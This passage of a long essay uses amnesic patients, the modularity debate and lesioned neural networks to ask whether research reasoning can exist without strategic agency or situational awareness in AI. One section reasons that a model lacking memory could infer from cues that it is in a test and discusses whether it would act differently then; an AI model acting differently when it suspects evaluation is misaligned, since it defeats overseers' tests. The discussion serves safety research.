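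An autopsy after K.C.'s death in 2014 showed severe damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is important for memory. His was 91 per cent smaller on the right and 83 per cent smaller on the left than in healthy people of his age. He also had injuries in many other places, including the frontal lobes, so it is hard to say which injury caused which loss. The abilities he kept are easier to interpret, since they probably don't depend on the tissue he lost.

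### A blank where tomorrow should be

*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reproduces a conversation between K.C. and the psychologist Endel Tulving, who had proposed the distinction between episodic and semantic memory. Tulving asked what K.C. would be doing the next day. After 15 seconds, K.C. said he didn't know. Tulving then asked him to describe his state of mind when he tried to think about it. "Blank, I guess," K.C. replied. He compared it to "swimming in the middle of a lake" with nothing to hold him up.

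K.C.'s mind went blank when he tried to picture his own future, while the professor also reported an empty mind, but whenever nobody was asking him anything. Formal testing confirmed K.C.'s difficulty. When Kwan gave him single words and asked him to imagine future events, the amount of detail he produced was below the 1st percentile.

His difficulty extended beyond the future to well-known fairy tales and Bible stories. He could recognize their details but couldn't put them together into a full story, even though these stories had nothing to do with his own life. He may therefore have lost the ability to assemble details into a scene rather than his sense of time.

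### Choosing between money now and money later

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, a tendency called delay discounting. Researchers can measure it without asking anyone to describe the future. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future decision‐making without episodic mental time travel*, used it to test whether K.C. could still take his future into account. According to YFile, York University's news site, they compared him with 18 healthy men. Everyone made hypothetical choices between a smaller sum now and either $100 or $2,000 after a delay of a week to ten years.

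Kwan's dissertation describes how such a task measures the value of a delayed reward. Suppose the first choice is between $2,000 in a year and $1,000 now. If the person prefers to wait, the immediate offer goes up to $1,500. If they take that, the next offer is $1,250, and each later change is half the size of the one before. After six choices, the offer is close to the amount that the person finds as good as waiting. If that amount is $1,400, then $2,000 in a year is worth $1,400 to them today. Repeating this for each delay gives a curve of how fast the value falls as the delay gets longer.

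K.C.'s discount rate and the consistency of his choices were both within the range of the healthy men. Like most people, he also discounted the larger delayed sum less steeply than the smaller one. The researchers had thought that someone who could not imagine the future might instead always take the money now, because the future meant nothing to him, or always wait for the larger sum, because the delay meant nothing to him.

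Yet K.C. could not imagine how he would use the money or explain why he sometimes chose to wait. In Kwan's later testing, he said he relied on a "gut feeling". When she pressed him about how he might spend the money, he supposed he would "put it in the bank".

Kwan considers whether patients like K.C. follow a rigid rule, such as rejecting every offer below a certain sum. Under that rule alone, $2,000 would be worth the same after a week as after ten years. But K.C.'s valuations fell as the delay grew, so he must have been taking time into account somehow.

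All six amnesic patients in Kwan's dissertation, including K.C., discounted delayed rewards at normal rates. *Episodic future thinking and future-based decision-making in a case of retrograde amnesia* (2018) describes another man, SG, who lost the memories of his entire life after a cardiac arrest. He too couldn't imagine events in his own future but made normal choices about delayed rewards.

### Whether people with amnesia are stuck in time

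Some researchers took the conversation with Tulving as evidence that people like K.C. are trapped in a permanent present and lack "temporal consciousness". The philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues object that the term's meaning has drifted. K.C. did lack temporal consciousness if it means remembering one's experiences and picturing future ones. But researchers also use the term for being aware that one has a past and a future, and the conversation doesn't show that he lacked this awareness. Craver put it more bluntly, "Have you actually tested what they know about time?", in *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, from Washington University in St. Louis.

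His team did test it. K.C. told them that he could change the future "by doing different things" but could not change the past, and that future events don't stay in the future "because time moves on". He put 10 of 15 events from his life in the right order on a timeline. Four of the five he misplaced were events he didn't know about, including three accidents that had knocked him out.

K.C.'s answers to a questionnaire about attitudes to time suggest that he cared about all this as well as knowing it. He scored in the 1st percentile for living for present pleasure, and two of his highest scores were for positive feelings about his past and for orientation to the future.

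K.C. also knew what kind of person he was. Before the accident he was a daredevil who worked as a roadie for rock bands. Afterwards he was calm and quiet, and he described himself that way when researchers asked. He must have learned this after the accident, without remembering any of the events he learned it from. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes a similar case, W.J., who temporarily lost access to her episodic memories after a head injury. She judged her own character traits consistently during the amnesia and after it.

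Craver and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that K.C.'s choices between gambles suggest he was sensitive to future regret. He preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Switching is inconsistent because the second choice is the first with both chances divided by four. Healthy people switch too, and one explanation is that they expect to regret gambling away a certain prize. But Gao and colleagues point out that K.C.'s switch might equally mean that regret isn't why anyone switches, and K.C. couldn't name a single regret of his own.

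### Where facts were not enough

K.C.'s knowledge of his situation had large gaps. He consistently thought he was about ten years younger than he was, as one would expect of someone who stopped storing most new information in 1981. He could not recall the floor plan of a library where he had worked for five years. He knew who he was much better than he knew his current circumstances.

He could understand those circumstances when somebody pointed them out. Shayna Rosenbaum, a psychologist who worked with him, told NPR (2014) that she believed he understood the importance of the research "in the moment", when the researchers drew his attention to his contributions.

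K.C. also chose badly when he had to learn from experience. He did poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks and have to discover that the two with the largest payouts lose money overall. He was neither reckless nor impulsive in another gambling game that didn't require him to remember earlier results, so he most likely failed because he forgot the results from each deck.

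Thinking about a future event makes healthy people more willing to wait for money, but researchers disagree about whether it can change amnesic patients' choices. When Kwan prompted her six patients with real plans, such as a granddaughter's birthday party, most of them responded about as much as healthy people did, but K.C.'s response was only at the 5th percentile. Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, report that their own patients' choices did not change at all when they were asked to imagine spending a particular sum, such as $54 at a bar. A patient can perhaps think about a granddaughter's party using known facts about the family, but has to imagine an evening at a bar from scratch.

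*The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced* (Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues, 2023) shows the clearest limit. Seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people chose between seeing a photograph immediately, partly hidden behind thick lines, and seeing all of it after a delay of up to 25 seconds, which they actually had to wait through. As the delays got longer, healthy people became more willing to settle for the partly hidden picture, while the patients tended to keep choosing to wait. Yet the same patients made normal choices about imaginary money.

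Most adults know roughly how they feel about getting $100 next year instead of today. But they have to wait 20 seconds for a picture of a landscape to find out how tedious that is, and then use the experience in their next choice. Patt and colleagues explain their results in much this way. Palombo and colleagues had already suggested that the difference between imagined and experienced delays might explain why hippocampal damage disturbs such choices in rats but had not seemed to in people. The match with the rats is imperfect, because most of those studies found that the damage made the animals less patient.

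Other evidence suggests that a different part of the brain matters more for taking the future into account. People tend to describe a task tomorrow concretely ("writing things down") and the same task next year abstractly ("getting organized"). In *Temporal Construal Effects Are Independent of Episodic Future Thought*, Rosenbaum, Halilova and colleagues (2022) tested 21 patients, including K.C., for this tendency. Most of them showed it, but some of those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did not. EVR, the accountant who made such bad decisions, was injured in roughly the same region, and damage there can also make people discount the future steeply.

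It might also help explain an apparent counterexample. According to *Subjective Time in Dementia*, people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment discount the future more steeply if their episodic memory and future thinking are worse. But these conditions affect much more than the hippocampus, so damage elsewhere could cause the steeper discounting.

### Inferring one's situation without memories

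K.C. is a poor example of a mind that reasons without situational awareness, because he kept much of his situational awareness as well as his reasoning. His case shows how hard it can be to remove situational awareness. He lost one route to knowledge about himself, yet his choices about the future stayed largely normal, probably because he could rely mostly on facts he knew about himself and the world. The photograph experiment supports this explanation, since the patients' choices became abnormal when their existing knowledge was no longer enough.

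An AI model could do something similar. Suppose a developer deletes every conversation when it ends, so the model has no record of earlier ones. The model may still have learned from its training text that companies build AI models and test them in invented scenarios. If a request then involves a company that doesn't exist and a password left in plain view, the model could infer that it is probably in a test, even without remembering any previous test.

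Deleting conversations would stop the model from using them to learn how its particular overseers behave, much as amnesia stopped K.C. from learning which decks lost money. But the model can still learn from training without keeping a record of the events that taught it, as K.C. learned some things about computers through repeated practice despite his amnesia.

The comparison is also loose because K.C. had 30 years of ordinary memory in which to learn most of the facts he later relied on, whereas a model may never have had personal memories. The patient H.C. is closer in this respect because she developed amnesia early in life. She also made normal choices about delayed rewards, although she could imagine future events well when researchers gave her fuller descriptions to work from.

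K.C. also knew least about his current circumstances, whereas a model may find its own the easiest thing to work out. The clues are often in the text it is processing, so it doesn't have to remember them from one day to the next. But a model wouldn't necessarily behave differently if it worked out that people were testing it. K.C. had preferences about his future as well as knowledge of it, and a model could have the knowledge without the preferences.

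A developer could go further and remove facts about AI from the training text. But a good researcher often works out things nobody has told them, which makes it harder to claim that Scientist AI would lack situational awareness.

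## The debate over whether the whole mind is modular

Case studies show which abilities particular injuries have separated, but not whether the whole mind consists of separable parts. If it does, that would be a more general reason to expect that research reasoning can exist without strategic agency. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about this since 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind*. A module is a mental component specialized for one job, and authors differ on how isolated it must be from the rest of the mind. Fodor held that perception depends on modules but reasoning does not. Supporters of massive modularity hold that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan.

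### Fodor's argument from science

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, infers that the visual system cannot use everything the viewer knows. He calls such a system encapsulated, meaning that it uses only its input and its own store of information. The blink reflex is similarly limited. You blink when a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, even if you are sure the friend would never hurt you.

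Thinking is different. A chess player's move depends on what the player knows about the game, what they believe about their opponent, and whether they even want to win. Fodor's model for this kind of thinking was scientific discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out the argument in steps, which in simplified form are:

1. The mind's central systems form beliefs.
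2. Any fact a person knows may bear on any belief, and how credible a hypothesis is depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes.
3. An encapsulated system cannot form beliefs in this way.
4. Modules are encapsulated.
5. Therefore, the central systems are not modules.

Both parts of the second step come from science. In the nineteenth century, physicists calculated that the Sun was too young for natural selection to have had enough time, so a claim about the Sun counted against a theory about animals. Astronomy also shows why scientists have to judge theories as wholes. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity, proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. The same approach failed for Mercury, which also strayed from its predicted path, and physicists eventually needed a new theory of gravity. Astronomers could not tell from the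 observations of each planet which response was right, so they had to consider how well each one fitted with the rest of their beliefs.

Fodor's later book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), turned this argument against massive modularity. Clarke explains in *The Mind Almost Works That Way* that Fodor thought a wholly modular mind could not infer the best explanation of a set of facts, because this depends on properties of whole sets of beliefs, such as simplicity. *Yes, it does*, a reply to the book, separates this problem from the problem of how a mind finds the relevant facts among everything it knows.

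Plans have properties of this kind too. News that the shops are closed complicates a plan to cook dinner but not a plan to eat out. If Fodor is right, judging a plan and judging a theory are difficult for the same reason.

Steven Pinker, whose account of the mind was the main target of Fodor's 2000 book, objects in *So how does the mind work* that Fodor models thinking on what a whole scientific community achieves over millennia, and that one person's common sense achieves much less. This objection weakens Fodor's claim about everyday thought, but the question here is about research. It also suggests that a researcher could contribute a good deal with limited knowledge. A chemist can publish a result without knowing any botany, and a botanist may later see why it matters.

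Fodor expected neuropsychologists to learn little about thought, because a system in which any information can reach any process is unlikely to have distinct parts in the brain. The multiple-demand network is active during many kinds of difficult task, which largely fits his view. But some patients with left frontal damage had trouble producing hypotheses yet could still recognize the right rule, so thought does seem to have some distinct parts.

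### The case for a wholly modular mind

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby used evolution to argue for massive modularity. Human ancestors repeatedly had to solve the same problems, such as finding food and choosing mates. If specialized mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones, natural selection should have produced a mind full of them. The philosopher Richard Samuels doubts this, because a few general mechanisms with a library of specialized programs might do just as well.

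Sperber's *In defense of massive modularity* (2001) calls his 1994 version of the view "an extremist thesis". The most detailed defense of the view is *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), in which the philosopher Peter Carruthers gives three main arguments.

One argument that the whole mind is modular is that complex living things evolve bit by bit, so evolution must be able to change one part of the mind without disturbing the others. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evolution cannot easily change the number of lungs without changing the body's left-right symmetry, and there seem to be similar constraints on the sizes of brain areas.

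Carruthers also argues that animal minds are modular and that human minds developed from them through small additions. Even if both claims are true, enough small additions could produce a mind that is no longer modular.

Carruthers considers the argument from computation the most important. It holds that a brain that had to search everything it knew before forming each belief would never finish, so its systems must have limited access to information. Samuels replies that a system can have access to everything without consulting all of it, just as someone with access to a whole library may take out only three books.

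Another difficulty, raised in Fodor's 2000 book, is that something has to send each piece of information to the right module, and a system that handles every kind of information would not itself be specialized. The anthropologist Clark Barrett suggests that no such system is necessary. Information could go into a common pool, and each module could pick out what fits it, as an enzyme binds only to molecules of the right shape.

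People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is also awkward for massive modularity. Defenders can reply that modules share parts, so someone with a good shared part does well on many tests. But then the theory gives less reason to expect clean separations between abilities. If the modules for research and planning shared a part, improving that part would improve both.

The definition of a module has also become less strict. For Carruthers, a module is a distinct system that is at least partly independent of the others, but it need not be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. *Modularity in cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) requires only functional specialization. By that definition, reasoning and planning could each have a module even if every injury that harmed one also harmed the other.

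Woodward and Cowie accuse evolutionary psychologists of using evidence for one kind of module to support claims about another, and of confusing how an adult mind works with how it developed. For the same reason, claims about how a mind reasons need to be kept separate from claims about how it acquired that ability.

### A patient who had trouble detecting cheats

The best-known lesion evidence in this debate comes from R.M., whose bicycle accident at 25 damaged the underside of his frontal lobes and the front of both temporal lobes. It also disconnected both amygdalae, which are important for emotion. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, tested him with Peter Wason's card task.

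Suppose the rule is that anyone who borrows your car must fill the tank. Each card stands for one person. One side shows whether they borrowed the car, and the other shows whether they filled the tank. The visible sides read "borrowed", "did not borrow", "filled the tank" and "did not fill the tank". The task is to turn over only the cards that could reveal a violation, which are "borrowed" and "did not fill the tank".

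Only 5 to 30 per cent of people choose correctly when the rule describes the world, but 65 to 80 per cent do when breaking the rule means cheating someone. People do equally well with precaution rules, such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask." If the mind uses one mechanism for both social and precaution rules, damage to it should impair reasoning about both.

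R.M. worked through problems about 18 social rules and 23 precaution rules. The researchers had tested each problem on 37 healthy people. They also tested R.B. and B.G., two patients with extensive brain damage that partly overlapped with R.M.'s.

| Percentage correct | R.M. | R.B. | B.G. | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution rules | 70 | 85 | 100 | 71 |
| Social rules | 39 | 83 | 100 | 70 |

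R.M.'s social score was not unusual by itself, since about 15 per cent of the healthy people scored 20 per cent or less. But those people did badly on every kind of rule, apparently because they paid little attention to what the rules were about. The gap between R.M.'s scores was 31 points, while the average gap among healthy people was about one point, with a standard deviation of 11.5. His gap was therefore about 2.6 standard deviations above average, enough to meet Crawford's stricter standard for a dissociation.

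A difference in difficulty probably does not explain the result, because healthy people found the two sets of problems equally hard, and the problems they found hardest were not the ones R.M. tended to get wrong. But Stone and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single dissociation, and they hoped someone would find a patient with the reverse pattern.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that such patients have other social difficulties. R.M. agreed with healthy people on only 82 per cent of judgments about which words refer to the mind, compared with 97 per cent for R.B. and 96 per cent for B.G. He also did worse at recognizing when someone had said something hurtful by accident. He may therefore have lost a broader ability to think about other people's minds rather than a module for detecting cheats. Stone and colleagues note that damage to either the orbitofrontal cortex or the amygdala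 can impair this broader ability without impairing cheater detection. R.B. and B.G. are weak evidence for that, however, because they did well on tests of both abilities.

Sperber supports massive modularity but has criticized the card task, because people may do little reasoning and just choose the cards that the wording of the rule brings to mind.

Whether R.M. lost a narrow module or a broader social ability matters little to the question of whether reasoning can survive without agency. In either case, he had trouble with reasoning that people need when dealing with others, but he reasoned normally about hazards and performed normally on the Tower of Hanoi. His family said he did not realize when people were taking advantage of him. Difficulty spotting cheats makes someone easier to exploit, but it does not make them less likely to cheat. R.M. also kept his own goals and volunteered at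 a hospital five days a week.

R.M.'s results are even less informative about research reasoning. The rules most like scientific hypotheses were descriptive ones, such as "If a person has arthritis, then that person must be over 40 years old." R.M. solved 17 per cent of the problems with these rules, and healthy people solved 34 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the problems were so hard for everyone that a real impairment could easily have gone undetected.

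### What research and planning might share on Fodor's view

Fodor assigned both belief formation and practical reasoning to the central systems. If the central systems are one general system, research and planning should be hard to separate. The case of PF, the architect who could no longer develop a vague idea into a design, fits this expectation, since scientists also have to develop vague ideas.

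But Fodor's argument shows at most that a system that forms beliefs needs access to whatever the person knows. There could still be more than one central system, because two systems could share that access. One could decide what to believe and the other what to do, and an injury could damage only the second.

The argument is a stronger reason to doubt that research is possible without situational awareness. If any fact may bear on any hypothesis, facts about the researcher may too. A scientist who gets a strange result has to consider whether their own equipment, habits or assumptions produced it. Someone who could not think about their own situation would miss some of these explanations.

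Goals seem easier to remove, at least from evaluating hypotheses. Wanting a hypothesis to be true is not evidence for it, so a system can judge evidence without information about what anyone wants. But choosing which questions are worth asking requires some view of what matters.

### Hypotheses as rehearsed actions

Carruthers's theory at first seems more favorable to a separation between reasoning and agency. *Practical reasoning in a modular mind* describes a simple module for choosing actions, which some animals may have. The module takes the strongest desire and searches for a belief about what action would satisfy it. If the animal can take that action now, it does. Otherwise the module looks for an earlier step that would make the action possible, and after a set number of steps it moves on to the next strongest desire. A thirsty animal that cannot see water might recall that a path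 leads to a stream, and take the path.

The module that chooses actions gets its beliefs and desires from other modules, so an injury could destroy it while the animal continued to learn about the world. If people were built like this, removing their agency might leave their knowledge and much of their reasoning intact.

Human thought is more flexible than this, and in *On Fodor's Problem* Carruthers asks whether a massively modular mind could produce it. His answer relies on language and mental rehearsal. The language system combines information from different modules into a sentence, which the person says silently. The sentence then becomes input to the other modules, which may draw new conclusions from it, and the cycle can repeat.

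Carruthers also explains new ideas this way. In *Creative action theory*, he proposes that creative suppositions are themselves rehearsed plans for action, whereas a common view is that people have a creative thought first and then act on it. A jazz musician can play a phrase without imagining it first, then hear whether it works. A scientist might similarly try out the words "suppose the illness comes from the water" and see what follows. Carruthers suggests that people then judge such sentences much as they judge what others tell them, by their consistency, simplicity and fit with the facts.

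In *Mental Actions*, Carruthers (2025) counts inner speech, memory search and even ideas that seem to come from nowhere as actions, but does not count judgments. An accompanying blog post, *Mental actions*, argues that when people's minds wander, they unconsciously decide to switch to thoughts that seem more relevant to their concerns. If this is right, people use some of the mechanisms of agency to think of a hypothesis, but accepting or rejecting it is not an action.

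The patients who start nothing themselves offer a partial test of Carruthers's theory, which implies that they should have more trouble producing hypotheses than judging them. The professor with auto-activation deficit never found a sorting rule, and LD, the kitchen aide, could name hardly any rules but sorted well with hints. Both results fit the theory, but LD's difficulty continued after much of his inertia had gone, so it probably had another cause.

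The two people with severe aphasia who could still find hidden rules are harder for the theory to explain. Carruthers could reply that they rehearsed actions as visual images, which he thinks human ancestors did before they had language. He could also say that these puzzles did not require combining knowledge from different subjects, which is the role he gives language. Both replies are reasonable, but if either is right, language plays a smaller part in forming hypotheses.

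Even if Carruthers is right about creativity, the agency involved is limited. Rehearsing a sentence takes a moment and doesn't have to serve a months-long plan or involve deceiving anyone. The theory connects research most closely with self-started goal pursuit, because something has to start each rehearsal and choose which idea to try next. An outside prompt might do some of this.

### Reasoning as a means of persuasion

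Sperber and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly to help people argue, both to persuade others and to judge whether to accept others' arguments. If they are right, reasoning was part of dealing with other agents from the beginning.

The theory could explain some common mistakes. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, for example, most people tested only numbers that fitted their own guess, much as someone trying to win an argument collects examples for their side. Mercier and Sperber also point out that people solve the abstract version of Wason's card task much more often after discussing it in a group, where they have to answer objections.

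Neither finding is decisive. Looking for examples that fit a hypothesis is often a sensible way to test it, even for someone with nobody to persuade. Groups may do better simply because one member finds the answer and can explain it.

Even if the theory is true, it describes what reasoning evolved for rather than what a reasoner needs today. A person working alone can use an ability that evolved for argument to prove a theorem. The case of the mathematician who misread faces suggests that exceptional reasoning doesn't require every social skill, although he may have been able to argue well.

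Persuasion also doesn't require deception, since an honest scientist persuades colleagues by showing them good evidence. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a researcher working alone is likely to be too easily satisfied with their own arguments and would benefit from critics. Needing critics would make research more social, but it wouldn't give a researcher a reason to mislead anyone.

### Different levels of description

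Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, think the whole debate rests on a misunderstanding. They compare the mind to vanilla ice cream, which one can describe by its taste, the structure of the vanillin molecule, or the physics of its particles. All three descriptions can be true, but it would be a mistake to look for the taste in a drawing of the molecule.

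Pietraszewski and Wertz distinguish three levels at which the mind can be described. The intentional level describes a person who notices things, wants things and makes decisions. The functional level describes mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, with no central self in charge. The implementational level describes the physical brain. They argue that Fodor's modules belong to the intentional level, because they are the parts of the mind outside the central self's control. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" for mechanisms at the functional level, so they and Fodor have been arguing about different things.

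Egeland (2024), as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replies that the two sides do disagree about something, because most supporters of massive modularity think that modules deal with a restricted subject matter as well as being specialized for a function, and some opponents reject that claim. Samuels's dispute with Carruthers over how much information a mechanism can access is also about the functional level, and clearer terms would not resolve it.

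"Strategic agency" describes what a whole mind does, so a mind can have it even if none of its mechanisms does. In Carruthers's simple module, the step that searches for a useful belief has no desires, although the thirsty animal does. Similarly, finding no component with goals in an artificial mind would not show that the whole system had none.

A good argument for massive modularity would make separate systems more plausible before anyone examines a patient, and a good argument for one central system would make them less plausible. As in Davies's example, that initial plausibility affects what someone should conclude from a double dissociation.

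The debate over whether the whole mind is modular cannot settle whether research reasoning can exist without strategic agency. Separate modules may still depend on one another, so removing the one that plans could leave a researcher unable to design experiments. A non-modular mind could also lose one ability and keep another, since even artificial networks without separate modules can.

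## Damaging artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the network gives the right outputs. Researchers can damage the same network thousands of times, in any part, and compare the effects with the network's design, which they already know. Psychologists have used such experiments to check whether a double dissociation reveals separate modules. More recently, researchers have started disabling parts of large language models, which are much closer to the systems people want to use for research.

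### A network that reads words by their meaning

Some people with brain damage read concrete words, such as "tart", much better than abstract words, such as "tact". One patient, PW, read 67 per cent of concrete words and only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. The traditional conclusion would be that the brain has separate systems for the two kinds of word.

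*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged this conclusion with a network that had no separate components for them. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1991) explains how a network of this design works. Thirty-two units represent a word's letters and send signals through ten intermediate units to 98 units that represent its meaning. Ten "clean-up" units exchange signals with the meaning units and turn a roughly correct meaning into an exact one. More layers then convert the meaning into speech sounds.

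The network learned 40 words, in pairs that differed by one letter. The concrete words had an average of 18.2 features of meaning, such as being alive or being found in woods, and the abstract words had 4.7.

Removing connections between the letters and the intermediate units mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while removing clean-up connections mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones. Concrete words have more features for the clean-up units to use, so the network can often read them even when the signal from the letters is poor. The clean-up units help little with abstract words, so reading those words depends more on that signal and suffers less when the clean-up units fail. In Plaut and Shallice's tests, the network read abstract words better than concrete ones only when half or more of a set of clean-up connections had been removed.

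Both kinds of word used both pathways, but to different degrees, like two tasks that draw unequally on two shared resources.

*Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) reports that random damage to just one pathway in Plaut's network could also produce either deficit. Two lesions of the same size in the same place remove different connections, and some connections matter more for concrete words and others for abstract ones. Plaut saw this as a reason to be careful with studies of single patients. Someone who saw only the two most extreme lesions might infer two modules from a difference partly due to chance.

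Malharin and colleagues tried a simpler network, in which letters connected directly to meanings and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections. Damage to the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

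The count included any copy that did worse on one kind of word, however small the difference. Crawford's stricter standard would probably exclude many of these copies.

### Why larger networks gave a different answer

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1995. Bullinaria restates their argument in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. When a network that is learning to read practices "dint", it also gets better at "tint", because the same adjustments help with both. Practicing "pint" makes it worse at "tint". Words that follow a rule therefore reinforce one another, and the network learns them sooner and more securely than exceptions. When the network is damaged, it loses words in the reverse order, starting with the exceptions.

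This produces a single dissociation, in which the rule survives and the exceptions are lost. Bullinaria and Chater also found the reverse pattern in small networks, but it disappeared in larger ones. In a small network, one unit's contribution to an output can be larger than the total, because many contributions cancel out. Removing that unit can change the answer in either direction. Bullinaria found many such contributions with 30 intermediate units but very few with 100. A network may need tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task requires before these chance effects stop mattering.

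Bullinaria and Chater (1996) concluded in *Double dissociation, modularity, and distributed organization* that double dissociations in distributed networks typically do not "scale up". A distributed network spreads each task over many units, none of which matters much individually.

Bullinaria replies to Plaut that the two pathways already did partly different jobs, so it is unsurprising that damaging them produced opposite deficits. On this view, Bullinaria and Plaut disagree mostly about whether to call the pathways modules. This reply explains Plaut's main result but not the finding that damage to a single pathway could produce either deficit. The network's small size may explain that finding, since all the information about a word's letters had to pass through ten units. Malharin and colleagues' network has a similar weakness because its words have at most four letters, so each meaning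 unit gets very few signals from them.

Bullinaria later produced a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network. The network learned 200 items that followed a rule and 20 exceptions. The exceptions appeared about 30 times as often during training, which made them about as secure as the rule. Removing units and removing connections then affected the two kinds of item at different rates, and certain amounts of damage produced opposite deficits.

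This required a careful balance between two influences on learning and two kinds of damage. Bullinaria points out that real languages may provide a similar balance, because rare irregular words tend to become regular or die out, leaving mostly common irregular words.

These experiments offer another explanation for why reasoning and agency sometimes appear separate. Suppose a network uses the same units to solve science problems and make long-term plans, but has been trained far more on science. General damage would probably ruin its planning first, which might look like evidence of a separate planning mechanism.

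### A circuit and a drawing network

Double dissociations can also mislead people about a machine that does have distinct parts. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, analyzed an electrical circuit of the kind that stores one bit of computer memory. The circuit has seven components and can do two tasks. In repetition, it copies each "a" or "b" that arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps producing one letter and ignores whatever arrives afterward.

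Chater and Ganis worked out the effects of 30 different faults:

| Effect of the fault | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| Only repetition fails | 5 |
| Only rehearsal fails | 9 |
| Both fail | 16 |

The circuit has no module for repetition or for rehearsal, though someone who saw only these results might suppose it had one for each. The faults that spared rehearsal made the output stick at "b" once a "b" had arrived. That ruins repetition, where the output has to keep changing, but in rehearsal the output is supposed to stay the same.

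Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, describe a network that draws spirals and loops. Each unit has only a small influence, and every unit takes part in both tasks. This answers an objection from Shallice, who had dismissed earlier examples because they relied on a few especially important units.

The network calculates each new value from the previous two:

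next value = λ × current value × (1 − value before that)

Plotting each value against the one before it gives a spiral if λ is below 2 and a closed loop if λ is above 2. The network uses 1.95 to draw a spiral and 2.05 to draw a loop. If damage removes more of the connections that increase activity than of those that reduce it, λ might effectively shrink by 5 per cent. The setting for loops then becomes 2.05 × 0.95, or about 1.95, so the network draws spirals for both tasks. If damage raises λ by 5 per cent instead, the setting for spirals becomes about 2.05, and the network can draw only loops.

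This network shows a double dissociation without having separate parts, but the result depends on two tasks whose settings are very close to a tipping point. Ganis and Chater accept that one such network doesn't show that brains, or distributed networks in general, behave this way.

Chater concluded in 2003 that double dissociation can't serve as a general method for finding modules, and Davies later reached much the same conclusion. This weakens the mechanism claim more than the existence claim, because the damaged circuit and the drawing network both lost one ability and kept another.

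### When the fault comes before the training

All these networks were intact when they learned. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan impaired a network before it learned. The network had to produce the past tenses of English verbs, including regular ones such as "liked" and exceptions. An intact version produced them all correctly.

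In one impaired version, the researchers removed 80 per cent of the connections before training. In another, they left the network intact but hid the regular ending in 60 per cent of cases, much as a child with a hearing problem might miss the faint "d" in "loved".

| Percentage correct after training | Regular verbs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 100 | 100 |
| Few connections | 75 | 22 |
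| Regular ending often hidden | 38 | 97 |

The second impairment is more relevant to AI safety because the network was undamaged. It learned exceptions almost perfectly but didn't learn the regular ending well, although a single system can learn both. A network can therefore acquire one ability without the other even if the two don't have separate mechanisms. Leaving examples of the other ability out of training may be enough to cause this.

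This gives some support to the acquisition claim. But a verb ending is easy to withhold from a model, while planning appears throughout the record of human science, in every account of why someone ran one experiment before another. A developer who removed all the planning would also remove much of what a model could learn about research.

### Specialized neurons in language models

Modern language models are far larger than any of these networks, so Bullinaria's worry about small numbers of units applies much less to them. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of whether these models develop specialized parts. The study used six models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Its 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer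 code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

To find the neurons that mattered for a task, the researchers used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They multiplied the change in each neuron's activity between the two problems by how strongly that neuron affected the model's answer. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 on the first problem and 1 on the second, and each unit of activity shifts the model's output toward the right answer by 0.2. The neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.2, or 0.4. A neuron that responds to the difference but has no effect on the answer scores zero.

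The researchers selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 in each model. They disabled these neurons while the model did a different task. As a control, they also disabled neurons selected for tasks in other areas, to check that the damage was specific.

| Neurons disabled | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same area (percentage points) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other areas (percentage points) |
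|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
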